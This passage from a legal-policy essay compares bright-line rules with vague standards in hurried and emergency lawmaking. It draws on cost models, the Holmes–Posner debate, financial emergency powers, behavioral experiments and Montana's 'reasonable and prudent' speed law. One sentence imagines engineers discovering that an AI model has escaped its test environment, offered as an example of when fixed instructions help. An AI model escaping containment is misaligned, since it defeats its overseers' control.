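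The invented figures can show when waiting would cost less than passing the hurried rule. Suppose a year's delay would let the legislature enact the well-made rule, and ignore for now any change in the technology. If the hurried rule would otherwise stay in force for all five years, waiting costs less unless the year without a law costs more than about 27 per act. But if the legislature would replace the hurried rule with the well-made one after a year, the two laws together cost 1,170, and waiting costs less only if the year without a law costs less than about 10 per act. A legislature that reliably revisits its emergency laws can therefore justify passing them on much weaker evidence of danger.

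Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would give such promises little credit. He argues that new technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT, has provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protect established companies and replace long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". If he is right about how these laws turn out, 27 is closer to the real test than 10. But a year without a law could cause a loss far greater than 27 per act if the harm were permanent.

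Fagan and Khan's own model adds a reason to act early, which is that people prepare for laws they can see coming. A crisis will arrive at an unknown date, if it arrives at all. Lawmakers announce that a protective measure will take effect at time t, and people then decide how much to spend on precautions that make it work better. A planned sea wall, for instance, might persuade residents to stay and repair their houses. The level of precaution, θ, is the share of the remaining risk that the measure and the precautions together remove. If precaution costs θ²/2, the authors' solution simplifies to

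θ* = ((u − v) / r) × ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−rw) f(w) dw

Here u is the yearly benefit people enjoy before a crisis, v is the lower yearly benefit they would have during a crisis with the measure in place, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. The integral adds up the chances f(w) of a crisis at each date w after the measure takes effect at t, giving less weight to distant dates. Precautions help only if the crisis comes after t. A later t makes that less likely, so people prepare less. Lawmakers who count on these preparations should therefore act sooner than lawmakers who take the level of preparation as given. But if they act sooner, they know less and may spend resources on a measure against a crisis that never comes.

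The model assumes that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, and it leaves out free-riding. AI developers may want to avoid a disaster as much as anyone, but each also wants to release its products before its rivals do. Some might respond to a distant starting date by rushing to release products before it. Fagan and Khan also fix the content of the policy in advance and leave only the date open. People can prepare for a rule because they know what it will require, but they can do much less to prepare if they know only that "reasonable care" will become compulsory in eighteen months. This is a further disadvantage of leaving a standard undefined.

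### A good rule that ages

The well-made rule can lose its advantage as technology changes. A compute threshold, for instance, goes out of date if developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. If the error cost per act rises by 2 a year, the rule costs 4.2 per act in its first year, 6.2 in its second and 8.2 in its third, when it exceeds the standard's 7. With 40 acts a year, the rule's early savings still leave it 16 ahead in total at the end of the third year, but it is 112 behind at the end of the fourth.

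The comparison assumes that the legislature never revises the rule. If it spent another 100 every two years to redraft the rule from scratch, the rule would cost an average of 258 a year at 40 acts a year, against 280 for the standard. At ten acts a year, redrafting would not be worthwhile, since even the best schedule, a redraft every third year, would cost about 95 a year against 70 for the standard. The break-even point is 28 acts a year. In a changing field, lawmakers can spread the cost of a rule only over the acts that take place before the next redraft, rather than over every act it will ever govern, as they can in a stable field. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, can force them to face that cost.

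Change also makes detail a worse investment. Fon and Parisi examined this connection between specificity and obsolescence in 2007. In the earlier example, the refined rule cost 50 more to draft than the crude one and saved 0.4 per act. Suppose its finer distinctions go out of date faster, so that its error cost per act rises by 3 a year instead of 2. In the second year it costs 6.8 per act, compared with 6.2 for the crude rule. It would therefore have to recover the extra 50 in its first year, which takes 125 acts.

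Writers on AI often cite obsolescence as a reason to prefer standards. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) relies on Kaplow's distinction to propose standards for when developers may train language models on copyrighted work. It argues that the risks are uncertain and that rules can quickly become obsolete, but grants that rules would give developers and copyright holders much-needed clarity.

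But a standard can also become outdated because, as Kaplow points out, precedents make it more like a rule. Courts that follow a decision about last year's technology are applying last year's line. If this raised the standard's error cost by 1 a year, the standard would cost 7, 8, 9 and 10 per act in successive years, and the rule would not become the more costly of the two until its fourth year. A standard keeps its full advantage only if officials are willing to depart from their own earlier decisions, and the more readily they do so, the harder they are to predict.

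The law can also affect the speed of change. In the economic model in *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth*, companies decide how much to invest in research partly by considering what law they will face once the new technology exists. A company just above a compute threshold would have an extra reason to look for methods that use less compute. Some of the 2 a year might then result from the rule itself, and a legislature that estimated the drift from years before the rule existed would expect the rule to last longer than it does.

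### If computers make precise law cheap

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that technology will eliminate the trade-off. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast number of simple commands and send each person the one that fits the situation, called a micro-directive. If such tools cut the drafting cost of the well-made rule from 100 to 30 without adding errors, it would overtake the standard at the fourth act, and a deadline would do much less damage. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that computers favor standards by making it easier to predict how courts will apply them. If advice under the standard cost 1 instead of 4, the standard would cost 4 per act and the well-made rule would never catch up. More recent experiments suggest that machines can at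 least apply existing law reliably. In an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner reported that AI models made no mistakes in deciding which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. He suspects that this rigidity may be a weakness in a judge, and he warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. For hurried lawmaking, the more serious obstacle is that a machine needs a precise goal. Legislators who settled on "unreasonable risk" because they couldn't agree on a number would have no such goal to give it, and for a new technology there would be few past decisions from which to infer one.

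## The dispute over whether emergencies call for rules or discretion

The cost analysis covers how a deadline affects the people who write the law, but not how pressure affects the people who have to act in the emergency. American legal scholars have argued about this for years, mostly with the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008 in mind. Some want officials to follow rules fixed beforehand, while others want them to have discretion to decide what each situation requires. Legislatures often grant discretion by writing a standard, so the dispute also bears on the choice between rules and standards.

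### Two nurses and a bag of blood

Stephen Holmes (2009) opens *In Case of Emergency* with a story about his daughter, who was in a coma after a serious fall. Two nurses rushed into her room to prepare a transfusion. Although every minute mattered, they took the time to follow a script. One read the blood type aloud from the bag, and the other read the patient's name and blood type from her chart. Then they swapped the bag and the chart and repeated the check.

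Holmes, a law professor at New York University, thinks they were right because urgency makes people worse at deciding. Under stress they freeze, panic or fixate on one danger and miss another. They are also slow to admit a mistake and change course. The script takes a little time and catches an error that could kill the patient. It also saves time, since nobody has to work out how to check the blood or who should do it. A team can rehearse a script and teach it to new staff, which it can't do with discretion.

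Some hospital rules allow no exceptions, such as the rule that nurses must always wash their hands. Holmes thinks this rigidity is useful because exhausted people would otherwise find reasons to skip washing. He cites a surgeon's report that bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units fell by two thirds within three months of the units adopting a five-step checklist. This is evidence that a short rule can prevent errors among trained people who already know what to do. But steps like washing hands and putting on sterile gowns are everyday routines, so the result is weaker evidence about emergencies that nobody has seen before. The surgeon also complained that a research-oversight office had since banned the checklist for violating rights to informed consent, which Holmes takes as an example of a bad rule obstructing a good one.

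Holmes was criticizing the administration of George W. Bush. Its defenders argued that fighting terrorism required freedom from inherited rules such as the Geneva Conventions and habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. They accused people who wanted to keep those rules of underestimating the danger. Holmes replies that emergency staff follow protocols precisely because they understand the danger. He says that people facing a new threat should drop any rule that stops them from responding effectively. He also thinks people can improvise while following rules. Nurses who check blood by script, for example, can still help devise an unusual treatment for an unusual injury.

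Holmes also argues that defenders of discretion confuse urgency with novelty. Emergency rooms deal with urgent problems that are mostly familiar. The danger that terrorists would acquire a nuclear weapon was new, but it would last for decades, which left time to consult people and revise plans. When there is no time to think, he recommends first-order rules, which tell people what to do, such as washing their hands before inserting a stent. For a new and lasting danger, he recommends second-order rules, which tell people how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. Lawmakers may be unable to say in advance when the government is allowed to hold a suspect without charge, but they can set the procedure officials must follow first. By Kaplow's timing test, that procedure is a rule, even though the decision it leads to remains open.

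### Posner's reply

Eric Posner answers that rules suit situations that recur. Hospitals transfuse blood constantly, so whoever writes a protocol can learn from a long record of where mistakes happen. He argues that officials had no such record after September 11 because nothing similar had happened before. This is close to Kaplow's point about common and rare chemicals.

Posner also points out that protocols are only presumptions, which medical staff follow until something about the patient gives them a good reason to depart from them. If so, emergency room protocols are presumptive rules, like California's lower speed limits. Holmes's hand-washing rule does not fit this description, but many medical protocols probably do. The analogy then helps Holmes less, because a president who sets aside the Geneva Conventions could say that he is treating them as a presumption too. How much a presumption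 constrains him depends largely on who may declare an exception and whether anyone else checks the reasons.

Holmes expected the objection about novelty. He says that although the threat may have been new, the people responding to it were as prone to panic and tunnel vision as anyone before them. He also argues that the rules the administration set aside came from long experience. Laws against torture developed partly because abused prisoners give unreliable information, and criminal courts learned to punish individuals instead of their relatives or communities partly to stop cycles of revenge. A sympathetic review in Jotwell emphasizes this history, describing the constraints Holmes defends as "pre-tested, often long-evolved".

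The two arguments apply to different kinds of rules. Posner's is strong against rules that dictate conduct, since nobody could have written a procedure for matching blood before doctors knew about blood types. It is weaker against rules about how to decide, because those depend only on decision-makers repeating the same mistakes. A technology's novelty is therefore a serious reason to distrust a fixed number, but a much weaker reason to distrust a requirement that someone outside the project review an irreversible step.

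### Writing a rule and applying it

Both men distinguish between developing a rule and applying it, which matters in hurried lawmaking. The nurses applied the protocol in an emergency, but the people who wrote it had done so at leisure. A legislature that passes a law two weeks after a disaster is developing the rule during the emergency, so everything Holmes says about stress applies to the legislators. They may fixate on the danger in the news, overlook a worse one and be reluctant to admit the error later, and a bright-line rule would entrench their mistake in law. His argument therefore supports rules that already exist when a crisis begins. It gives very little support to rules written during the crisis, and may even count against them.

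A standard is not always the better choice for a hurried legislature, because it leaves the decision to somebody else, who may not have more time. An official who has to apply it next week will be under the same pressure as the legislators, with less guidance than a rule would give her. If most cases arise years later, she can judge them calmly. One AI law might cover both situations. Engineers who find that a model has got out of its test environment need to know immediately whether to shut it down and whom to call, while a regulator assessing the same company's safety plan can take months. A fixed instruction is more useful to the engineers, provided that it is the right one.

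Posner and Vermeule (2009), in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, recount that after September 11 the White House first asked Congress for open-ended authority to "deter and pre-empt terrorism". Congress limited the authority to force against those connected with the attacks and enacted the measure on September 18. The law roughly settled whom the president could fight, but it let him use "necessary and appropriate force", which is a standard. The meaning of that phrase took years to work out. In 2004 a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that the law allowed the government to detain enemy combatants, and critics widely rejected the administration's attempts to justify surveillance with it.

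Civil libertarians complained that Congress had acted in a panic. Posner and his co-author Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, think that haste alone does not determine whether Congress or the president wins a negotiation. They argue that the more impatient side makes more concessions, and that a president whom voters will blame for the next attack may be more impatient than Congress. They cite the real changes legislators obtained in 2001 despite the short timetable, including a sunset clause in the Patriot Act, which gave the police and other investigators new search and surveillance powers. Such bargaining can limit how much power a hurried law grants, but it doesn't give legislators the facts they would need to decide where to draw a numerical line.

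Holmes and Posner were arguing mainly about presidents, so neither directly shows what a legislature should write. Holmes wants officials to give reasons, hear dissent and consult people outside their own circle. For Congress, this favors keeping second-order rules for legislators, such as committee hearings and expert testimony, even when time is short. It does not settle whether the statute should contain a bright-line rule or a flexible standard. Posner's reply gives legislators a reason to doubt that old rules will fit a new threat. But presidents with discretion can reverse a bad decision the next day, while legislators usually have to pass another statute. To get the flexibility Posner values, they would have to give the decision to an agency or the president and trust whoever received it.

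### Deciding before the crisis

In *Clarity Before Crisis*, Menon (2026) wants Congress to write rules for financial emergencies before they happen, defining what triggers an agency's special powers, what the agency may do with them and for how long. He calls these "legible emergency powers". He particularly objects to two existing provisions, both of which have already had expensive tests.

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, to make emergency loans to firms that are not banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", a phrase the Act does not define. After the Fed acted to prevent the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, its former chairman Paul Volcker said that it had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers", according to Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial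 Crisis*.

The Fed went further in September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and, the next day, the insurer AIG disclosed enormous losses on credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against other people's defaults. AIG's failure could have left thousands of clients without this protection and forced them to sell assets into a falling market. The Fed offered to lend AIG up to $85 billion over two years, secured by all of AIG's assets. In return, a trust for the benefit of the Treasury would hold 79.9 percent of AIG's shares, and the Fed replaced the company's chief executive. As Posner and Vermeule put it, the transaction was a loan in form but a purchase in substance, and the statute authorized only loans.

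The other provision concerns failed banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and normally has to deal with a failed bank in the least costly way. The systemic risk exception lets the government waive that requirement if following it would have "serious adverse effects" on the economy or financial stability. The government used the exception in March 2023 to guarantee all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Menon points out that they were only the sixteenth and nineteenth largest banks in the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), the FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion in losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne.

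The $250,000 limit on deposit insurance is a bright-line rule. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, objects that Congress meant the limit to prevent guarantees as sweeping as these. But because Congress wrote an exception as a standard, the limit works as a presumptive rule, and large depositors may now expect the government to make the exception again. That would give them less reason to care whether their bank is taking foolish risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Menon adds that vague powers make an agency's next move hard to predict and leave nobody able to judge afterward whether it went too far.

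But he somewhat overstates how little Congress settled in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024) describes five statutory requirements for using the systemic risk exception. The Treasury Secretary has to make the finding, and can do so only after consulting the president and receiving written recommendations from at least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Fed's. In Holmes's terms, Congress left the substance open and wrote second-order rules for deciding it. Those rules didn't prevent the guarantee in 2023, but no agency could have given it alone.

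Menon offers two older statutes as better models. The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, lists the natural catastrophes that can count as a major disaster, from hurricanes to volcanic eruptions. It then requires the president to appoint a coordinating officer immediately and sets out that officer's tasks. The Defense Production Act requires the president to make four findings, including that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. Menon says such triggers are specific or largely quantifiable and let officials act confidently because they know they have legal authority.

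Yet the passages he quotes contain no numbers. A hurricane counts as a major disaster only if the damage is of "sufficient severity and magnitude" to warrant federal help, and one of the four findings depends on whether there would otherwise be "appreciable hardship". By Kaplow's test both phrases are standards, though much useful detail surrounds them. Congress settled only the procedure and the general category of event beforehand. It could do this for disasters partly because hurricanes and floods recur, which is Posner's condition for a good rule.

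Financial panics also recur, but in less familiar forms. Menon suggests that Congress list the types of financial event that qualify as unusual and exigent, though he does not draft the list. A list from the 1990s might well have included a run on a large bank but omitted an insurer's losses on credit default swaps. Menon accepts that regulators could not use their emergency powers for an unlisted event, and he thinks the added certainty is worth it. This limit is easier to accept if states and private firms can fill the gap, as he hopes, with measures such as state deposit insurance and agreements among banks to lend to one another. But states and firms might not be able to raise enough money in a fast panic.

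A more general objection to his proposal is that Congress lacks the expertise to write such detailed laws. Menon replies that Congress can hire its own experts, as it did in the 1970s when it created the Office of Technology Assessment. He also doubts that vague laws put experts in charge, since the White House increasingly directs the agencies. A legislature considering AI laws would face the same choice, and advisers hired only after an accident would be of limited help in drafting a law within two weeks.

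### Relying on courts afterward

Menon was answering Saffarini's *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation* (2025), which would leave much more to judges. Saffarini thinks that since 2008 financial agencies have repeatedly used emergency powers when there was no real emergency. He compares this to crying wolf, and warns that it creates incentives that make future financial turmoil more likely. If agencies expected courts to examine their reasons closely, they would save these powers for genuine crises. The prospect of close review has become more credible since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. On this view, Congress could keep its vague wording, and judges would gradually work out what it means.

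The worry about false alarms is much older than modern banking law. In 1952 Justice Robert Jackson suggested that the framers of the Constitution suspected emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *Emergency Powers and the Youngstown Concurrence* (Balkinization, 2025) revisits his remark. Holmes agrees that officials have reason to exaggerate threats that outsiders cannot observe. A factual trigger would make exaggeration harder if outsiders could check the fact. The same applies to AI, where a company or a security agency may be the only one that has seen the evidence of danger.

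Menon objects that a bank can run out of cash within hours, long before a court could rule. The possibility of losing in court years later may still influence regulators, but if they are unsure of their authority, it might lead them to delay a rescue that is both necessary and lawful. Menon also cites two conflicting rulings on section 13(3) from 2012, four years after the AIG loan. In his account, a federal court in New York deferred to the Fed, while the Court of Federal Claims found that the Fed had no authority to take AIG's shares.

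Courts can move faster when a legislature prepares them to. Legal History Blog's *Baylin Duryea on Judicial Review of Wartime Price Control* (2025) describes a special Emergency Court of Appeals that heard challenges to the government's price-control orders during the Second World War. Ordinary courts have also become quicker in some cases. *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* (Chachko, 2026) compares two disputes over detention and removal. An American citizen held as an enemy combatant after September 11 waited three years for the Supreme Court to require basic procedural protections. When the Trump administration began deporting alleged gang members under a 1798 wartime law, the Court intervened within weeks.

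Judges' attention is limited, though. Farrier (2026), in *Trump 47 and the Judicial Burdens of Presidential Unilateralism*, reports that litigation over the president's powers in 2025 put extraordinary pressure on federal judges and included a record number of emergency applications from the administration to the Supreme Court. In Kaplow's terms, this pressure is part of the application cost of vague powers.

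### Whether law restrains a government in a crisis

Posner and Vermeule doubt that better statutes or bolder judges would change much. Borrowing from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, they argue that legislatures and courts "come too late". Before a crisis, nobody knows whom an emergency law will help. This uncertainty ought to make the law fairer, but it also gives legislators little reason to push for one. Once the crisis begins, a legislature has too many members and too many procedures to manage events. Presidents and agencies act first, and Congress mostly adjusts what they have done.

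In an emergency, presidents tend to rely on whatever old statute is available. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. After September 11, the Bush administration used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to cut off al Qaeda's funds, even though Congress had passed that law to restrict the president's power to seize property. Congress then passes new legislation, as it did with the bank rescue law of 2008. In Posner and Vermeule's summary, Congress grants the executive most, but not all, of the power it asks for.

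One of Posner and Vermeule's examples weakens the claim that a number is harder to evade than a phrase. In 2009 the Obama administration wanted the FDIC to insure buyers of banks' bad assets. A statute limited the agency's exposure to $30 billion, but officials read it as permitting up to $850 billion of insurance because the FDIC could always cover its losses by charging banks higher fees. Posner and Vermeule call this interpretation strained. The $30 billion figure was clear, but officials got around it through their reading of what counted toward it.

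Laws that Congress wrote in calmer times have often done little better. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress cancel a president's declaration of emergency, but the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in 1983. Congress now needs a majority large enough to override a presidential veto to end an emergency. Chachko counts 54 declared emergencies still in force, up from 30 in 2013. Congress also tightened section 13(3) after the AIG rescue to bar loans to insolvent firms and rescues of individual firms. In his work on the Fed's emergency lending during the COVID-19 pandemic, Verret argues that these limits have not constrained the Fed in practice and proposes letting private parties sue to enforce them. If he is right, Menon's clearer statutes would still need court enforcement similar to what Saffarini describes.

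*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the claim that crises produce most banking laws. It finds that a wide range of events leads to financial legislation, usually when one determined advocate assembles a temporary coalition. Congress may therefore have more chances to legislate before a crisis than Posner and Vermeule allow, though someone has to take up the cause.

Recent court decisions are even harder to reconcile with their view. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 Act did not authorize the president's tariffs. Customs officials expect to refund roughly $166 billion. Chachko places the ruling in a series of decisions against presidents of both parties, including those against Joe Biden's pandemic eviction ban and student debt cancellation. In her account, judges became less willing to defer as presidents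 stretched emergency statutes to cover ordinary domestic policy, and as the targets became companies with the means to sue.

That explanation also limits what the cases prove. Judges who reject a tariff justified by a long-running trade deficit might rule differently in the week after an attack. The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (2026) welcomes the ruling but notes that it left open a crucial issue about how far courts may review a president's use of emergency powers. The government had already collected the tariffs when it lost, but this mattered less because it could still refund the money.

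Most of this evidence concerns laws that restrain a government, whereas an AI law would mainly restrain companies. A president can reinterpret an inconvenient legal limit and dare others to object, but a developer that did the same would answer to a regulator, which would usually have no reason to accept a strained reading. Posner and Vermeule's doubts apply more directly to any clause that lets the government seize, halt or exempt an AI system in an emergency. They would also apply if officials came to see a developer as too important to national security to hold to the rules.

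## Experiments and field evidence on how people respond to precise and vague law

In the cost comparison, the choice between a rule and a standard often depended on the error cost, which depends on how people behave under each. People may go right up to the limit when a rule is precise. When it is vague, they may read it in their own favor, or give up things the law was never meant to stop because they fear breaking it. The evidence on these possibilities comes from experiments with online volunteers and finance executives, and from Montana, where drivers lived under a vague speed law for three years.

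### A stereo at 99 decibels

Korobkin illustrates the first problem with a city that bans noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after 10 p.m. A selfish reveler will play his stereo at 99 decibels by an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbor, even if he could easily close the window or wear headphones. The limit can also change how considerate people behave. Some who would have been louder will turn the music down because they want to be good neighbors, but others may conclude that 99 decibels is neighborly and turn it up.

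Suppose the city bans "unreasonable noise" instead. Economic analysis predicts that if people dislike risk, many will be quieter than the law requires. Korobkin adds that people tend to interpret ambiguous information to their own advantage, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In one set of experiments he cites, people playing the plaintiff and people playing the defendant read the same account of a lawsuit, and each group thought the facts favored its own side. A reveler will probably find his own noise reasonable, so the bias leads to more harmful conduct and less over-caution than the economic analysis predicts. It also leads to more lawsuits, since both neighbors expect to win.

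Judges and juries are prone to hindsight bias: people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A court that knows an accident followed may therefore find a precaution inadequate even though it was sensible at the time, which makes a standard over-inclusive in practice. Under a rule, the court does not have to decide what was sensible. Korobkin reports that even trained and experienced decision-makers have trouble avoiding this bias, though it does less harm when the law refers them to the customs of a trade. A new industry, however, may have few customs.

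Korobkin says that some psychological biases are reasons to prefer rules and others are reasons to prefer standards, and that behavioral analysis cannot yet show lawmakers which biases are stronger.

### Waiting for a green light

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, measured how tempted people are to read a situation in their own favor. They recruited 1,620 Americans online and gave each 20 points, worth £1 in total. Participants had to move a circle past a red traffic light to a finish line, and lost a point for every second they took. The researchers told them that the rule was to wait for green, and that nobody would be punished for breaking it.

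For some participants the light changed straight from red to green after 12 seconds, while for others it turned yellow after nine seconds and green after 12. American traffic lights do not show yellow between red and green, so its meaning was unclear. Going on yellow saved at most three points, or 15 pence. Compliance was 58 percent without the yellow light and 39 percent with it. The effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.38, between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). The share of people who jumped the red light was the same in both groups, so the whole difference came from people who waited through the red light but went on yellow.

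Seeing someone else break the rule reduced compliance about as much as the yellow light did. When participants without a yellow light watched an earlier player go at nine seconds, while the light was still red, compliance also fell to 39 percent. Adding the yellow light to the bad example did not reduce compliance further, and watching someone obey made little difference. In a second study of 1,606 people, ambiguity made people disapprove less of bending the rule. Molleman and colleagues conclude that many people comply until they find an excuse not to.

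The experiment only partly tests a standard, because the rule's wording was the same for everyone and only the situation was ambiguous. There was also no penalty, and no official would later decide what the rule had required. The experiment could therefore detect self-serving readings but was unlikely to detect over-caution.

Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, compared rules and standards more directly. They found that the two affected compliance differently only when people had information about social norms, meaning what others do or approve of. This is consistent with the traffic-light task, in which bad examples were important. *Why people follow rules*, which reports experiments on clear rules, likewise attributes most conformity to social expectations and to a readiness to follow rules whatever others do. With a new technology, people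 may not yet know what others consider acceptable, so the choice between a rule and a standard might matter less for compliance at first and more as habits form, although Feldman and Harel did not test this.

### How executives classify a lease

Experiments with accountants mostly point the other way, with the precise version producing the worse behavior. Many use a decision about how to record a lease. A company that records a "capital" lease has to show a debt on its balance sheet, while an "operating" lease makes its finances look better. At the time of the main experiments, American accounting required a capital lease when the lease lasted for at least 75 percent of the asset's expected life, which is a rule. The international version required one when the lease covered "the major part" of that life, which is a standard in the legal sense. (Accountants confusingly call both of them standards.)

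*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. The executives were less likely to report aggressively (in the way that flattered the company) when the accounting standard was less precise. They also agreed with one another more under that standard, although critics of vague law expect it to make people's answers vary more. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but had no effect under the vague one. Internal checks may therefore reduce some of the aggressive reporting that bright-line rules encourage.

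In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues repeated part of this work with 135 experienced finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh, more than half of them chief financial officers. Each participant played the controller, or head accountant, of a company about to fall just short of analysts' profit forecasts. Recording a lease as operating would close the gap. Participants rated how they would classify the lease from 1 (definitely operating) to 10 (definitely capital). Half read that the company's executives could sell their shares at any time, and half read that they had to hold them for at least five years.

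When the executives could sell their shares immediately, Hunter and colleagues found the same pattern as the earlier study, with more flattering reports under the 75 percent rule. The pattern reversed when executives had to hold their shares. The average rating under the "major part" version fell from 6.9 to 5.1, toward the flattering choice, while under the 75 percent rule it rose by 0.8, too little to distinguish from chance. A difference this large between the two changes would occur by chance alone 2.6 percent of the time. These accountants therefore reported less flatteringly under the vague rule only when their bosses had short-term incentives.

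The two studies also differ on why vagueness restrains people. In the 2011 study, part of the reason seemed to be fear that regulators would second-guess an aggressive choice. The later study found no sign that this fear explained its results, but it did find that concern for the lease's economic substance helped explain why accountants using the vague version were more cautious under short-term incentives. If that is right, the phrase "the major part" made them think about what the lease really was, which is more attractive than simply frightening them.

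The two versions may also not have been equally strict. On average, participants who had used the vague version took "the major part" to mean about 63 percent, well below 75. Some of them may have recorded a capital lease simply because they thought the law covered more leases. Hunter and colleagues adjusted for this, and their results did not change. But when they kept only people who put the phrase between 70 and 80 percent, only 26 remained in the vague group, and the evidence became weak.

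The precise version also required judgment. The lease ran for seven years with an option to renew for an eighth, and participants had to decide whether the renewal price was low enough for the extra year to count. A bright-line rule is only as certain as the measurement it depends on, as with the FDIC's $30 billion limit.

Several smaller studies found that precise rules help people who already want a favorable answer. In *Effects of the type of accounting standards and motivation*, which tested 96 accounting students, those with a motive to report aggressively were more likely to do so under numerical thresholds. *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact* (2009) found that experienced auditors were more willing to let a client manage its earnings under precise requirements. Hunter and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Peytcheva paid people in a way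 that favored calling a picture a rabbit rather than a duck. The form of the guidelines made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under the vaguer guidelines.

Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Imhoff and Thomas reported in 1988 that when a new American requirement moved capital leases onto the balance sheet, companies that had relied on them switched heavily to operating leases. The companies seem to have arranged their leases to fall just outside the definition of a capital lease, but the requirement also gave them a new reason to avoid capital leases, so the precision of the definition may not fully explain the switch.

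A later survey experiment with 616 financial officers from the United States, Asia and Europe found about the same amount of earnings management under American and international requirements. According to Accounting Today's *Earnings Management Just as Bad under IFRS as US GAAP*, those using the vaguer international requirements relied more on accounting choices, while the Americans relied more on changing the business itself, for example by delaying spending to reach a profit target. Although the countries also differ in regulation, the result suggests that judging a law by only one kind of evasion can be misleading.

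Vagueness made volunteers at a traffic light behave worse and accountants behave better, probably partly because the volunteers didn't have to justify themselves to anyone, while accountants are used to explaining their choices to auditors and regulators. This is a guess, because the experiments also differ in their participants, stakes and tasks. If it is right, a vague law needs a regulator who can ask hard questions.

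### Pandemic orders

Governments wrote many COVID-19 restrictions in a hurry, so the pandemic is an obvious source of evidence. In Britain, *Law and Compliance during COVID-19* found that most people said they were willing to comply strictly, though some occasionally bent the rules and compliance declined over time. People were confident that they understood the restrictions, but confusion grew as the restrictions became more complex. This suggests that even precise orders can become hard to follow when there are many of them.

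During the first wave of Covid-19, ministers put some restrictions in law and others only in official guidance, and the public often did not know which was which. *Undermining loyalty to legality* (2022), based on a national survey from that period, reports as its central finding that people were more likely to comply with a restriction if they believed it was law. These results do not directly compare rules with standards, and people may exaggerate their own obedience in surveys. But if a hurried government fills out a broad duty with informal guidance, people may take the guidance less seriously than the law.

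American courts might also strike down vague orders. The Policing Project's *COVID-19 Stay-at-Home and Social Distancing Enforcement* advised officials to use specific language because an unclear order might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts had struck down Montana's speed law for that reason in 1998.

### Montana and the driver doing 85

Montana adopted its duty to drive at a reasonable speed in 1955, and this was the state's main limit on speed until the national 55 mph limit took effect in 1974, according to KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. When federal limits ended in 1995, the old law governed daytime driving again. At night, cars still had numerical limits of 65 mph on interstates and 55 mph on two-lane highways, according to Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*.

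Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1995), known as the "reasonable and prudent" law, required drivers to travel at a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. The law listed these factors but not how much each one counted.

At about 8 a.m. on Sunday, March 10, 1996, Rudy Stanko overtook a highway patrol officer on a rural two-lane road. The officer followed him for eight miles at a steady 85 mph, then ticketed him. The facts, as told in the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), closely match Schauer's imaginary example of a careful driver. The day was dry and clear, with hardly any traffic, and Stanko had a nearly new sports car with good tires. He said he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident. But the road was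 narrow, with hills, curves, no shoulders and occasional bumps from frost. The officer thought 85 was unsafe there but gave no opinion on what speed would have been safe. Two juries convicted Stanko.

On appeal he argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague. American courts can strike down a criminal law as vague if it fails to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Montana's court presumes that laws are valid and requires a challenger to prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt.

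The state's attorney general told the judges that about 190 officers patrolled the roads without specific guidelines on what speed broke the law. One judge described a new car on a clear, dry day in light traffic and asked what speed would certainly be legal. The attorney general said it depended on the place and the officer's discretion. "So I just don't know?" the judge asked. "You don't know," the attorney general replied, adding that the statute offered plenty of guidance.

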